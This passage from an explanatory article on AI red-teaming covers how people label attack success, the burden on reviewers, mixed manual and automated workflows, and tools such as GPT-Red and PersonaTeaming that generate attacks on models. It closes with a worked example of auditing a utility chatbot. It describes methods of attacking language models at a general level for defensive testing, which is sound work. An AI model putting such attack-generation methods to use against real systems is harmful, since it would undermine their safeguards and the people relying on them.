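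People also define what counts as a successful attack. Before Casper and colleagues could automate their search for false statements, they had people label 20,000 statements, with two labels for each, and the two labels often differed. Another program can't settle these disagreements just by matching one of the labels, because someone has to decide what standard the developer wants.

Programs can misjudge the simplest cases too. The supposed success against GPT-5.6 in the old contest data was one such mistake, and a person had to find it. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand and used human judges when contestants appealed the software's decisions.

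Checking also means reading the worst answers. Automation spares people from inventing the attacks, which may be the more harmful part of the job, but a reviewer who sees only what a classifier has flagged no longer has dull conversations between the offensive ones. Reading all of Perez's 18,444 flagged answers at 30 seconds each would take about 154 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

Content moderation has gone through a similar change. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the two fields and argues that automation should complement human judgment and protect red-teamers' skills and well-being. If programs do all the easy attacks, beginners will have fewer chances to learn, and a company may later have nobody on staff who can tell when the programs have missed something.

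### Mixed workflows in 2026

Many attackers already combine manual and automated work. On Crucible, 187 of the 347 efforts that involved automation also included work by hand. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. Some users probably wrote a program only after getting stuck, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the manual work did any harm. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and then have programs try many variations.

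Automated red-teaming tools leave different tasks to people. At OpenAI, people set GPT-Red's goals and decide which parts of a web page, email or file it may change. GPT-Red then finds the attacks, which OpenAI uses for testing and training. With PersonaTeaming, a tool by Deng and colleagues, people stay involved in individual attacks by writing the personas and editing the tool's suggestions.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a more automated system that aims to reduce weeks of work to hours. In one assessment, it produced 674 attacks on a Llama model, with a reported success rate of 85%, and sorted the results into categories without human help. The examples include a job description for a software engineer that used gendered language, which is worth fixing but far less serious than instructions for a weapon. A person still has to decide which of the several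 hundred reported successes to deal with first.

The electricity company from the earlier example could combine manual and automated testing without building anything like GPT-Red. The customer who relies on a ventilator finds that the chatbot treats her question about a planned power cut as routine. She and the staff agree on what a safe answer must include. A language model then writes 5,000 versions of her question, varying the customer's equipment, wording and language, and an automated judge checks whether the chatbot's answers meet that standard.

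Suppose the judge passes 4,800 answers and flags 200. The team reads the 200, then checks a random 100 of those that passed. If all 100 are safe, the rule of three means that up to 3% of the passed answers, or 144, could still be unsafe. Checking 400 and finding no errors would reduce this to 36. The rule applies here because the team picks the answers at random, but it covers only the situations the program included. The Bengali speaker needs to check the Bengali answers, and the ventilator user should read some of the passed answers because she may notice something missing from the standard they wrote together.
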